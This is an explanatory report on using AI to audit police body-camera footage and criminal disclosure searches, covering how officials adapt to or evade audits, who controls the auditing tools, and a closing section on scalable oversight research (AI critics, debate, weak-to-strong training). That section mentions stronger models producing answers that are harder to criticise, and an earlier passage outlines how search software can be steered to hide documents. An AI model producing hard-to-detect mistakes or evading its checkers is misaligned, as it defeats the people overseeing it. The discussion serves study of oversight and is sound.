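An auditor can also repeat the search's mistakes when choosing a group of documents to check. If text-recognition software cannot read a detective's handwriting, the classifier will miss the note about Hale, and so will an auditor who selects documents by searching for Hale's name. It would be better to define some groups by facts that do not depend on the text, such as who created a file, when, and on which device.

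Auditors can quickly find out whether reviewers stopped too early by reading the documents just below the tool's cutoff, which ranked highest among those it rejected. They also need to read some from near the bottom of the ranking, because helpful documents of an unfamiliar kind may be there.

The Serious Fraud Office's four reruns worked much like a targeted sample. Once the Office knew about the fault in the punctuation rule, it sensibly corrected its search terms, which led reviewers to documents the rule could have hidden. But these searches could not have found anything inside a container that Autonomy had failed to open, a problem the Office did not discover until its first review was nearly complete.

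An auditor who finds 12 missed documents should give them to the software as examples and run the search again. The auditor then needs a fresh sample to check the new search, because the software already has the right answers for the old one.

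## How people change their behaviour when an AI audits them

Testing an AI auditor shows how well it works on records that officials have already produced, but they may produce different records once they know about the auditor. If a police department announces that software will check every body-camera recording for unlawful searches, and the number of recordings it flags then falls by half, officers may be making fewer unlawful searches. They may also have learned to say "consent" at the right moment or to leave the camera off.

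The table sorts the possible responses by what they do to the audit.

| Response | Effect on the audit | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Real compliance | Results improve because conduct has improved | A separate measure that the official cannot influence improves too |
| Compliance only with what the auditor measures | Results improve, but other conduct does not | Scores rise while outcomes that nobody scores stay the same or get worse |
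| Moving conduct to where nobody records it | The auditor has less to check | Recordings or notes become scarcer, but calls and arrests do not |
| Flooding the reviewer with documents | Important items become harder to find | The number of documents jumps and the useful share drops |
| Influencing how the tool is set up | The tool misses certain items | Someone else's search of the same files finds much more |
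| Ending the audit | There are no more results | A cancellation or ban follows soon after embarrassing findings, and nothing replaces the audit |

None of these signs proves that anyone meant to evade the audit, because recordings also become scarcer when batteries fail, and any big investigation produces a lot of documents. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that tracks all six responses to an AI auditor, so the best causal evidence comes from audits by people.

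### A certain audit in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Javanese villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme. Olken randomly selected subdistricts containing 283 of the villages. Before construction began, officials in those villages learned that government auditors would definitely check the project and read out the results at a public meeting. The other 325 villages had the usual chance of an audit, about 4%.

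Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples from each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. The team also built four short test roads to see how much sand and rock is normally lost when nobody steals any. Olken counted the difference between the estimated cost and what the village claimed to have spent as "missing" spending.

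Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7% in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in villages certain of an audit. This difference of 8.5 percentage points narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When culverts, retaining walls and other small works were included, the difference was 9.1 points and clearly significant. One alternative calculation for the roads alone gave a difference of only 4.8 points.

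Most of this looks like real compliance. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from a research network that promotes such experiments, reports that the audits led villages to put more materials into the roads. Olken's own breakdown also shows an increase, but it isn't statistically significant. The threat of an audit alone seems to have been enough, because villages that auditors visited only after construction improved about as much as those they also visited during the work.

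The auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but did not check who had worked on it. Relatives of village officials were about eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project in audited villages than in the others, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. About 30% of all households had someone working on the project. Olken leans towards favouritism as the explanation, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but calls the evidence "by no means definitive". Officials under scrutiny might instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

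Even with a certain audit, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. A simple model of deterrence helps to explain this. An official who is tempted to steal can expect a penalty of

p × q × S,

where p is the chance of an audit, q is the chance that an audit leads to a penalty, and S is the size of the penalty. Olken raised p from 0.04 to 1, a 25-fold increase, and missing spending fell by only about 30%. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but usually a badly kept ledger or an improper tender rather than proof of theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending there would have fallen to about 6%.

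Software that reviews every recording also raises p to nearly 1, but it does not raise q or S. In New York, thousands of improper stops, frisks and searches led to formal discipline in only eight incidents. Ian Adams, who led the first Truleo trials, told Lookout Eugene-Springfield that he had not seen ratings from such software lead to misconduct investigations, since the ratings go to the officer or the officer's sergeant. Sharing ratings this way may be good for coaching officers, but it gives an officer who already ignores the sergeant little reason to change.

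A strong audit can also make other people less watchful. In Olken's experiment, inviting hundreds of villagers to meetings about the road spending had little effect on average. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later paper on the same experiment, found that greater participation by villagers reduced missing spending by a large amount where no audit was planned, but had no such effect in villages with an audit. A police department that adopts AI review should therefore check whether its sergeants start watching fewer recordings.

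### Avoiding the method with the most checks

Chile's national audit office, the Comptroller, checks how hospitals, ministries and other public bodies buy goods and services. A public body can hold an auction open to any qualified supplier or, in certain circumstances, give the contract directly to a supplier it chooses. The government had been promoting auctions, and the Comptroller expected that its audits, if they had any effect, would encourage them too. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found in *Distortion by Audit* that the audits discouraged auctions.

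In 2011 and 2012 the Comptroller used a secret score, based mostly on a body's size, to help choose whom to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff in the score were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than otherwise similar bodies just below it. Their share of spending through auctions was about 7 to 9 percentage points lower, and their share through direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher. The effect on a body that was actually audited must have been larger, because crossing the cutoff led to an audit for fewer than one in five, but the researchers warn that their data are too imprecise to estimate how much larger.

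More than half of the increase in direct contracts relied on an "emergency" justification, which is hard to disprove later. Contracts also became more likely to go to small, local firms and to suppliers the body had used before.

The explanation is the audit checklist, which contained 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts. When the Comptroller agreed to record every check in a further 105 contracts, auctions received more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors found twice as many infractions in the auctions.

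Suppose an official has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step that an auditor checks. With 53 checks, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98⁵³ ≈ 0.66, or 66%.

With seven checks it is only 13%, so an honest official who wants to avoid trouble has a good reason to skip the auction, even though the auction is more transparent.

Audit penalties did not have to be severe to influence officials. Gerardino and colleagues surveyed 213 procurement officers, who thought formal sanctions were fairly rare but worried about their careers and reputations. Of these officers, 73% considered the overall consequences of a detected infraction at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. This gives some reason to think that even mild feedback from an AI auditor could influence officials, though perhaps not in the intended way.

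An AI that audits disclosure could make careful officers look worse if it simply counts errors. In England and Wales, a disclosure officer who lists 200 documents separately on the schedule gives the AI 200 descriptions to question, while an officer who writes "box of correspondence" gives it only one.

Gerardino and colleagues suggest remedies including checking the same number of steps for both methods, looking harder at the reasons officials give for using the simpler one, and reducing penalties for minor mistakes in the longer one. For a disclosure schedule, the auditor could open the box of correspondence first and count errors per document instead of per schedule.

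The two studies are good evidence that people adapt to the particular checks they face, and there is no obvious reason they would stop when software runs the checks. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. A village builds one road and then waits for the audit, while a patrol officer might receive a score every day and quickly learn what raises it. Some officers in the first Truleo trials admitted to doing this. Police work also has no equivalent of digging up the road, and the closest substitute is to have people review recordings blind.

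A signed certificate is especially easy to produce without doing what it certifies. New York requires prosecutors to certify that they have given the defence the evidence it is due. According to an opinion piece in City Limits, some have certified this while knowingly withholding important documents, and some officials accuse defence lawyers of exploiting the law to get cases dismissed. The piece isn't neutral, since it argues for keeping the law. If a prosecutor did withhold documents this way, an audit that only checks for the certificate would miss it.

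### Conduct that nobody records

Police officers have some control over what audio an AI auditor receives. In Eugene, Oregon, department policy requires officers to record stops and other investigative encounters but lets them choose whether to record some other street encounters. Their cameras generally switch on automatically near a patrol car with its siren on, or when an officer draws a Taser.

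An auditor can check whether officers are avoiding the camera by comparing recordings with dispatch logs, arrests and radio traffic. Suppose a team answers 100 calls a month and records 95. If it still answers 100 calls after the department introduces the auditing software but records only 70, a supervisor should ask about the missing 25. Comparing the team with a neighbouring one that doesn't have the software would show whether all the cameras had become less reliable. The comparison is more trustworthy when cameras record automatically, because officers can't easily influence when recording starts.

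Officers can leave stops out of the written record even when their cameras are running, as the undocumented stops in New York show. There is no sign that they did so because of AI. But an AI that audited only the encounters logged as stops would give officers a reason to log fewer.

A department could reduce this risk by auditing a sample of all recordings, regardless of how the officer labelled the encounter. Detectives are harder to check. If they expect software to read every notebook, they may phone a colleague about a witness's doubts instead of writing them down, and the call might leave no trace except a gap in the notes.

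### Burying evidence in a large disclosure

Prosecutors can comply with a disclosure rule and still make the evidence almost impossible to find. Civil lawyers have used this tactic for decades. *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*, a chapter in a book on technology and civil justice, lists producing "reams of irrelevant documents" among their traditional methods.

Suppose a defence lawyer has 20 hours to read a file and needs one minute per document. If the file contains 1,200 documents, six of them helpful, the lawyer can read everything and should find all six. If prosecutors add 118,800 irrelevant documents, the lawyer can read only 1% of the file and, if they choose documents at random, would find an average of 0.06 helpful ones.

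An AI would reduce the lawyer's reading, but not by enough. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the extra documents, the lawyer would have 2,376 false flags to read, which would take about 40 hours. Prosecutors can therefore still overwhelm a lawyer who has a good tool by adding enough documents, though they need far more than if the lawyer had no tool.

Prosecutors who disclose very large files often aren't trying to hide anything. Prison Legal News' *Buried in Plain Sight* describes defendants who receive enormous files with no index, no forensic software and no time to search before a plea offer expires. It accepts that this may be a deliberate tactic or just the result of volume, poor funding and opaque software. The harm to the defendant can be the same either way.

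Even when the files are searchable, the defence may have to buy software to manage them, which can cost as much as an expert witness or far more, according to *Unable to Bear the Weight of the 'Document Dump'*, by the president of NACDL, an American association of criminal defence lawyers.

The best sign that prosecutors are deliberately flooding the defence with documents is a difference between what they use and what they hand over. If they work from an indexed database with duplicates removed but give the defence an unsorted copy, the volume of documents alone doesn't explain the difference. A judge can order them to provide the index.

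Open-file discovery largely removes the gamble that Justice Marshall described in *Bagley*, because prosecutors no longer choose which favourable items seem important enough to disclose. But it can also hinder the defence by allowing prosecutors to meet their duty with a document dump. Hartline and colleagues make this point, citing Ben Grunwald's *The Fragile Promise of Open-File Discovery* (2017). They add that open-file rules may not cover every case or kind of information, and that prosecutors may have good reasons to delay handing over some items, such as protecting someone's privacy or safety.

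Open files seem worth having, but mainly for defence lawyers with the time and tools to search them. They also omit anything a detective never wrote down. A prosecutor's office that measures its success by the number of pages disclosed would reward volume rather than usefulness. Listing the favourable items it had found, as well as disclosing the file, would save the defence a lot of work.

### Steering the search software

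The party that runs discovery software can influence what it finds. In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022), Guha, Henderson and Zambrano analysed how lawyers in civil cases might abuse it. According to Hartline and colleagues, the paper identifies at least six ways a lawyer could keep damaging documents out of the results while looking compliant to someone without technical knowledge. The paper concludes that the right review process can prevent such abuse.

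This analysis describes weaknesses but doesn't show how often lawyers exploit them. In a civil case, an opposing company may be able to hire experts to question the search, but a defendant with a public defender usually can't, and may not know that prosecutors used such software.

A badly configured search can look the same as a manipulated one. A punctuation fault in the Serious Fraud Office's searches hid documents for years, apparently without anyone intending it. An auditor should therefore test the search without trying to prove a motive first. The office can record the settings and labels, and an outside reviewer can repeat part of the search without knowing the original results. Guha and colleagues also want better measures of search quality, since a single good score can hide a serious gap.

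Police officers can also influence a tool openly by helping to decide what it looks for. Eugene's police chief, Chris Skinner, suggested bringing the right people together to choose words and phrases for a search of body-camera recordings. Officers should have some say, because they know which phrases are harmless. But officers who help write the list also know what it leaves out. Adams doubts that a list of forbidden words would make a good audit, partly because an officer may sometimes swear to calm a situation.

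### Unions and cancelled contracts

Two police departments, in California and Washington, cancelled Truleo, which analyses body camera recordings, after their unions objected. In January 2022, lawyers for the police union in Vallejo, California, sent the chief a grievance and a demand to stop using the software, complaining that the city had introduced it without consulting the union. Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023) reports that in late October a Truleo representative reminded the deputy chief about flagged recordings that supervisors had not reviewed. Within a week the deputy became interim chief, and about a month later he cancelled the contract.

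A Truleo employee told a civil rights lawyer that the new chief had cancelled because the software was finding unprofessional behaviour. This isn't a neutral account, because the company had just lost a customer and the lawyer was representing people suing the city. But the unreviewed flags are a warning sign whatever the reason for the cancellation, since a department that ignores the results of an audit it pays for has in effect already stopped auditing.

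The timing looked even worse in Seattle, where the police department renewed its Truleo contract on January 15, 2023, for two years and $400,000. Eight days later, a body camera recorded the police union's vice president laughing on the phone with its president, Mike Solan, about the death of Jaahnavi Kandula, a student hit by a police car. The department cancelled the contract on February 7. Solan said the cancellation came on the same day he complained to the chief, according to Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023).

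Carter reports in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny* that the department gave other reasons, citing labour concerns and the city council's apparent lack of interest. News stories about the software had appeared between the phone call and the cancellation, which could explain why the union complained when it did. The software might have flagged the call, but there is no evidence that it did, and a police employee eventually found the recording. The sequence of events is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the department was hiding anything.

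Solan's objection also had some merit. He said that officers weren't told about the software for about two years, and that the department should have negotiated such a change in working conditions. He told NPR, the American public radio network, that he did not oppose Truleo as such. Secrecy was also a poor way to deter misconduct, because an audit can't deter officers who don't know about it. Olken's villages, by contrast, knew about their audits before they had bought any materials.

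Auditing the footage also raises privacy concerns, because body cameras record victims, children and people inside their homes. The ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group, objected to software analysing the recordings, though it also called the cancellation troubling. In Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023), Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, replied that the software separates officers' speech from civilians' and concentrates on the officers. This safeguard depends on separating the speakers accurately, which proved very difficult in the New York study. Limits on who can see transcripts, and for how long, would address the privacy problem without ending the audit.

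Other unions have secured restrictions before departments adopt any software. Police officers in Long Beach, California, ratified a contract in December 2025, according to PublicCEO's *Long Beach Reaches Tentative Labor Agreement with Long Beach Police Officers Association* (2026). Long Beach Post's *Long Beach police don't want AI evaluating their work* reports that the contract, which the city council later approved, bars the department from using AI to evaluate or discipline officers until September 2028, including by flagging possible misconduct on recordings. The union had no particular product in mind but opposed replacing human judgment with AI.

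Unions also object to monitoring by people. In August 2026, the Connecticut state police union complained that supervisors and civilian staff had viewed live camera feeds without justification or notice, according to Inside Investigator.

Banning AI audits can leave police misconduct undetected, as a case in Eugene illustrates. A 2025 agreement between the city and the police union bars the use of AI to start or investigate misconduct allegations until the end of June 2027. In May 2026 an officer resigned after a recording of him making racist remarks on the phone became public. The department had not found the remarks itself. A defendant in a minor theft case received the video through disclosure and published it. The department collects about 20,000 hours of recordings a year, far more than its staff could review.

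Skinner called it "not unusual" for a union to resist an indiscriminate search for misconduct, and said the department shouldn't go looking for problems that nobody has reported. That objection seems fair when a supervisor wants to search one unpopular officer's recordings for something to punish. It is much less convincing against checking everyone by the same published rules, because people who are mistreated often don't complain. Skinner also thought the city and the union could agree on safeguards, including human review.

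Under a fair agreement, officers would know which rules the software checks and could see the recording behind any flag, and a person would decide on discipline. If a union accepts an audit on those terms, it probably objected to the process. If it rejects every version, the department should at least have people review more recordings, since a ban on the software would otherwise leave most conduct unchecked.

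### Random or predictable audits

Officers can know the rules of an audit without knowing which recordings a person will review. Suppose supervisors watch 2% of recordings. If they choose at random, an officer who breaks the rules in 50 encounters has a

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%,

chance that they will watch at least one of the 50. If supervisors always watch the first recording of the week, the officer can behave well in that encounter and ignore the rules afterwards. Reviewing only encounters that lead to complaints is also predictable, because officers may be able to guess who won't complain.

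Predictable audits can still work. The villages in Olken's study knew that auditors would come, and stole less. They couldn't avoid the audit by choosing a different week, because the auditors examined the whole project. Predictability is a bigger problem when officials can shift their conduct to areas that auditors won't check, as the hiring of relatives in Indonesia and the shift to direct contracts in Chile suggest. Gerardino and colleagues also cite earlier research in which predictable timing made audits less effective.

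AI software can check every recording, so officers know that none of their encounters is exempt, while people watch a random sample that includes recordings with no flags. The human reviewers should assess what the software doesn't score, such as whether the officer had grounds for the stop. If officers' scores from the software improve but the human reviewers' findings don't, officers have probably learned to meet the software's criteria.

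Random human review is a weak deterrent against a single serious breach. If reviewers check 2% of recordings, an officer who plants drugs once has a 98% chance of escaping review. Checking every recording could raise the risk of being caught considerably, but only if the camera was on and the software can recognise what happened.

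## Who checks the AI auditor

Police departments and prosecutors' offices often choose the software that will check them. Aurora and Seattle bought their own tools for reviewing officers' recordings, and the UK's Serious Fraud Office reviewed its own faulty searches. An agency that controls its own audit can pick a lenient product, set it to flag very little, or cancel the contract. Researchers have tested how this conflict of interest affects pollution auditors in India, but they have not tested how far it distorts AI audits.

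### Who chooses and pays

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors need scientific qualifications, cannot audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report. But auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged the lower price were probably not taking all the measurements.

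Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants, randomly selected about half, and changed four things for those plants:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
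3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some of the other plants, where auditors did not expect it. In 29% of cases there, the auditor had falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Such false passes were 80% less likely under the new arrangement. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cut their emissions.

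Each plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Repeating the measurements would do little if lenient auditors still won more customers, and randomly assigning auditors would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

A company that sells auditing software might design it to flag less in order to keep a customer. The customer can also reduce the number of flags itself. Suppose a program scores each recording from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to show an unlawful search. If the police department raises the cutoff for a flag from 0.5 to 0.9, it will receive fewer flags, even though no one has falsified anything.

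To follow Gujarat's example, an outside body would choose the software and its settings, pay the vendor a fee that doesn't depend on the number of flags, and have people recheck a random sample of the recordings. Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy, because few companies sell these tools and a department can't easily switch every year. The outside body could instead assign the human reviewers at random.

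More accurate audits might change police conduct less than they changed factory pollution in Gujarat. The regulator there could have a factory's electricity cut off, and it penalised violations surprisingly often. New York's police department seldom disciplines officers for stops that its own audit section finds improper.

The UK Home Office plans to have a new National Police Service buy technology once for all police forces, instead of letting each force choose its own, mainly to save money and make their systems compatible. This would stop a force from shopping around for a lenient tool, but the police would still be the customer, and a fault in the tool could affect every force at once.

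An AI auditor and the research evaluating it can share a funder. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, the civil liberties evaluation of Truleo by law scholars, acknowledges research support from Arnold Ventures, which has also funded Truleo. The paper criticizes the product, but the shared funder is a good reason to have someone else test it.

*Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (Eddison-Cook, 2026) considers three ways to provide independent technical scrutiny in England and Wales. A statutory regulator would be the most independent, but could be slow to set up, and its checks might become a formality. An expert whom both sides agree on could examine how prosecutors used the software in a particular case, but would add a large cost to each case. Private companies could start soonest, but those best qualified to test the tools may also be selling them to the agencies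 under scrutiny.

Gujarat's experience suggests combining the first and third options. A regulator could assign private testers, pay them from a levy on the agencies that use the tools, and repeat some of their tests.

### Who can see the errors

Official plans for police AI usually rely on a person to approve what the software finds. R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*, for example, recommends that trained staff make the final judgments and that civilian review boards oversee policy. A person who reviews only what the software flags can protect officers from false accusations, but won't find what it missed.

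Suppose 10,000 recordings include 200 unlawful searches. The software flags 100 recordings, of which 60 show an unlawful search. A supervisor watches all 100 and correctly rejects the other 40. Every remaining finding is right, but the audit has missed 140 of the 200 unlawful searches. If the department then raises the cutoff until the software flags only 20 recordings, all correctly, the supervisor will reject none of them, and the software will seem to have improved even though it now misses 180 unlawful searches.

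In Gujarat, the colleges repeated readings that the auditor had reported as passes as well as those reported as fails. They could not have found any false passes by checking only the fails. Someone therefore has to review a random sample of the recordings or documents that the software did not flag, though a small sample may contain none of the rare items it missed.

The UK government set out its own safeguards in July 2026, in its response to Fisher's 45 recommendations and ten on disclosure from Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts. The table shows the safeguards that matter most for checking the software.

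| Recommendation | Government's answer |
|---|---|
| State that officers and prosecutors need not review every item by hand | Accepted |
| Write a protocol on the use of AI in disclosure | Accepted |
| Set up a group on disclosure technology that includes defence lawyers and judges | Accepted with changes |
| Use AI to help write the schedules of unused material | Accepted with changes, starting with pilots |
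| Have judges supervise disclosure more closely in the most complex cases | Will explore a pilot |
| Let the defence propose search terms for unused material | Accepted in principle, with the details undecided |
| Have an officer certify that the software was configured and operated properly | Prefers assurance by the whole organisation |

The government's response mostly promises to amend the code of practice under the 1996 disclosure act, although the Home Office press release describes the plan as "legislating" to allow AI. The response offers new legislation where necessary, when Parliament has time. PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing, will also pilot tools that summarise digital material and aims to extend them to all forces in 2027. Eddison-Cook expects lawyers to encounter such tools in live cases well before the government finishes the code and guidance. Keir Starmer's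 government published these plans and left office later in 2026, so its successor will have to carry them out.

The protocol will require human oversight, clear accountability and records that let others audit how an agency used AI. It will also set expectations for testing, including for accuracy and bias. The response leaves open who may read the records, so a defence lawyer might not be able to see a log of the software's settings.

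The new forum will have two groups. In one, police and other agencies will discuss standards and how to assess the tools' performance. The other will include police, other agencies, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges. The press release leaves the defence out of its list of members, but the response clearly includes it. Whether defence lawyers can influence the choice of accuracy measures will depend on how the two groups divide the work, which the government has not yet decided.

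The response sets no minimum recall for these tools and leaves the forum to agree on measures of accuracy. A single national minimum would be hard to enforce when few documents help the defence, but the forum could at least require agencies to report recall for those documents, along with the lower limit of the estimate.

Eddison-Cook worries mainly that people will keep making the decisions but base them on material that a machine has already filtered. A prosecutor can judge 5,000 documents very well and still never see the one that matters. This is a serious objection to relying on human control as the main safeguard, but a weaker argument against filtering, because prosecutors filtered large files with keyword searches long before they had AI. Reading a sample of the rejected documents would address much of the concern.

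*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, an evaluation of Truleo, recommends that departments get democratic authorisation before they use software that reviews police recordings, and then stay open to public input on how it is designed and operated. It notes that police increasingly use body cameras to investigate the public, although the cameras were originally meant to improve how officers treat people and to hold officers to account. If footage were public property, researchers and oversight bodies could use it to check the police and test the software without depending on the department for access. They would still need strict privacy rules.

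### Checking a search without opening the whole file

Confidentiality makes it hard for the defence to check a prosecutor's search. The simplest check would be for the prosecutor to hand over every document the reviewers read, including those they labelled irrelevant, but the irrelevant ones may contain private information about people unconnected to the case. Computer scientists have designed a way to check the labels while revealing far fewer irrelevant documents.

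Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan developed the method for civil lawsuits in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (2022). It needs a trusted third party, such as a court or an email provider, to hold the documents and run the calculations. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could use the same steps.

Suppose software arranges ten documents in a line, numbered 1 to 10, and a single cutoff separates the irrelevant ones (1 to 6) from the relevant ones (7 to 10).

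1. The prosecutor gives the third party all ten documents and identifies 7 to 10 as relevant.
2. The third party looks for "critical" documents. A document is critical if the prosecutor calls it irrelevant but a single cutoff would still work if it were relevant. Only document 6 is critical. If document 3 were relevant, for example, the irrelevant documents 4, 5 and 6 would lie between it and the other relevant ones.
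3. The defence lawyer receives documents 6 to 10 and labels each one.
4. If the lawyer agrees that document 6 is irrelevant, documents 1 to 5 must be irrelevant too, because they are further from the relevant ones.

The lawyer has now seen all four relevant documents and only one irrelevant document.

A prosecutor who hid a relevant document would do worse, exposing six irrelevant documents instead of one. Suppose the prosecutor calls document 7 irrelevant. Document 7 then becomes the critical one, so the lawyer sees it and disputes the label. Once a court agrees with the lawyer, nobody has confirmed that any document is irrelevant, and the third party has to release all ten. If the prosecutor hides document 9 instead, no single cutoff fits the labels, and the third party releases everything immediately.

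Real documents differ in many ways, so the cutoff becomes a boundary in many dimensions, and more documents are critical. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* proves that if such a boundary perfectly separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones, no method that guarantees the lawyer every relevant document can reveal fewer irrelevant ones than the paper's protocol does.

Evidence that helps the defence may not fit this assumption, because an alibi and a secret deal with a witness can look completely different. Dong, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols*, extended the method to cases where no flat boundary perfectly separates relevant from irrelevant documents, and to reviewers who make mistakes. They tested it with continuous active learning on document collections from a 2009 legal search exercise. Compared with handing over every document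 the reviewers read, the new method lowered recall by at most 10% and revealed up to 75% fewer irrelevant documents. If that approach exposed 20,000 irrelevant documents, the new method might still expose 5,000.

In these tests, the side doing the search always labelled documents honestly. The proof shows that recall stays close to the best possible even with dishonest labels, but only for documents arranged on a single line, as in the ten-document example. The results are therefore good evidence that the check can protect privacy, but much weaker evidence that it would catch someone determined to cheat in a real case.

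Criminal cases add two difficulties. The third party can check only the documents it receives, so the method could not have found the files that the Serious Fraud Office never opened. The method also selects documents by position, not sensitivity, so a critical document might name an informant. A judge would need the power to withhold it, and then the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Who can challenge the result

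An officer accused because of a flag can ask to see the recording and get help from a union or a lawyer. But a defendant usually cannot know that a search missed something, so the defence needs a right to test a clean result without first proving it wrong.

Leveson proposed letting the defence suggest search terms for the unused material, subject to a judge's decision, and see the results. The Home Office accepted the principle that the defence should have tools to scrutinise disclosure decisions. It has not decided how this would work, partly because police and prosecutors worry about delay and cost.

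Search terms would not help with a handwritten page like the detective's note in the invented pharmacy case, but a list of documents might. The government has agreed to metadata schedules, which list documents using structured data such as dates and authors. If a schedule showed that the detective wrote a page two weeks after the identification, Moss's lawyer would have a reason to ask for it.

Fisher's Intensive Disclosure Regime would give the defence more information in the most complex cases. The prosecution would tell the court exactly how it had configured and used its software, and the judge could order more detail. The defence would have to say whether it agreed with the search methods. At a special hearing, the judge would decide how to give the defence information about the software and possibly access to it. The government has promised only to explore a pilot, so for now defence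 lawyers may have to rely on the prosecution's willingness to explain its methods.

Without seeing any confidential documents, the defence could ask for the software's settings, the number of files collected and searched, and the number of helpful documents that reviewers found in a random sample of the rejected files. If the sample was too small or contained several helpful documents, the judge could order another search.

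Deadlines might make late challenges harder. The government will ask the committee that writes criminal court rules to consider what judges should weigh when the defence applies late for disclosure, including the reasons for the delay and how far the defence engaged with the prosecution's disclosure plan. Such a rule could discourage lawyers from holding back a complaint for tactical reasons, but it shouldn't penalise them for a fault they could not have known about. Richard Morris's lawyers, for example, could hardly have objected to the Serious Fraud Office's punctuation rule before the Office told them about it.

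A right to challenge the software is also of little use to a lawyer who cannot afford to exercise it. Eddison-Cook warns that firms doing publicly funded work may lack both the technology and the expertise. The government agrees that legal aid fees should support early work on disclosure, but few lawyers claim the payments it introduced in 2021 for work done before a suspect is charged.

### Who answers when it is wrong

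The proposed certificate would have put an officer's name on a document that the defence could see. Police and prosecutors objected to personal certification, and the government prefers to describe the whole organisation's checks. A good argument for this is that an officer may have no way of knowing whether a company built its software properly, and could sign the form as a routine or take the blame for someone else's mistake. But if nobody has to sign, each person can assume that someone else checked the settings.

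It would be better for the officer to certify what was searched and how, and for a named senior official to certify that the organisation had tested the software, so that neither had to vouch for something they could not check. The contract could require the company to report faults to every customer as soon as it found them.

The government has accepted that prosecutors should investigate whenever the Court of Appeal quashes a conviction because of a disclosure failure, and consider whether the same failure affected other cases. These reviews would help contain a software fault, but the office at fault would be investigating itself, and only after somebody had found the missing evidence, taken the case to appeal and won. A fault found in testing should trigger the same review.

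Fisher also wanted one person to oversee the disclosure reforms and regularly review the whole system. For now, three senior civil servants, each from a different department, will meet periodically while the government decides on broader changes to how the criminal justice system is run. These officials can monitor policy, but they are not independent of the government that is promoting the technology.

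Gujarat's rules are tougher, at least on paper. If the regulator finds that an auditor filed an inaccurate report, it can cancel the auditor's certification and void the auditor's reports on other factories. A court or regulator could treat a faulty search tool the same way. Every clean result that the fault might have affected would no longer count until someone repeated the search, and the defence lawyers in those cases would receive a notice explaining why.

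## What AI audits of people imply for scalable oversight

A court can throw out a faulty tool's results only after someone has shown that the tool was wrong. Showing this is harder when the AI is better at the task than the people checking it. Researchers have worked on this problem, called scalable oversight, for about a decade, usually with AI systems as the ones being supervised. Their proposals are all meant to let a weaker supervisor, a person or a less capable model, check a stronger system.

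### Critics, debates and weaker judges

In the invented pharmacy case, suppose a model has read the whole police file and concludes that prosecutors gave Moss's lawyer everything they were required to disclose. A judge has an hour to decide whether to believe that conclusion.

The judge could use an AI critic, a second model that looks for faults in the first one's conclusion. The critic might point out that page 44 of the notebook is missing from the defence's receipt, which the judge can check in a minute. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Critics may therefore improve only enough to offset the more convincing mistakes of larger models.

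Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a method in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. A false argument must contain an error somewhere, and the opposing model can point the judge to it. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved that if both models played perfectly, a judge with limited computing time could settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems thought to be far too hard for that judge alone. Real models don't play perfectly, so the method needs testing.

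Developers can also train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and hope it becomes more accurate than those labels. Burns and colleagues tested this idea, known as weak-to-strong generalization. An auditor trained on court rulings would need to become more accurate than the rulings, because many are poor guides to whether officials broke the rules.

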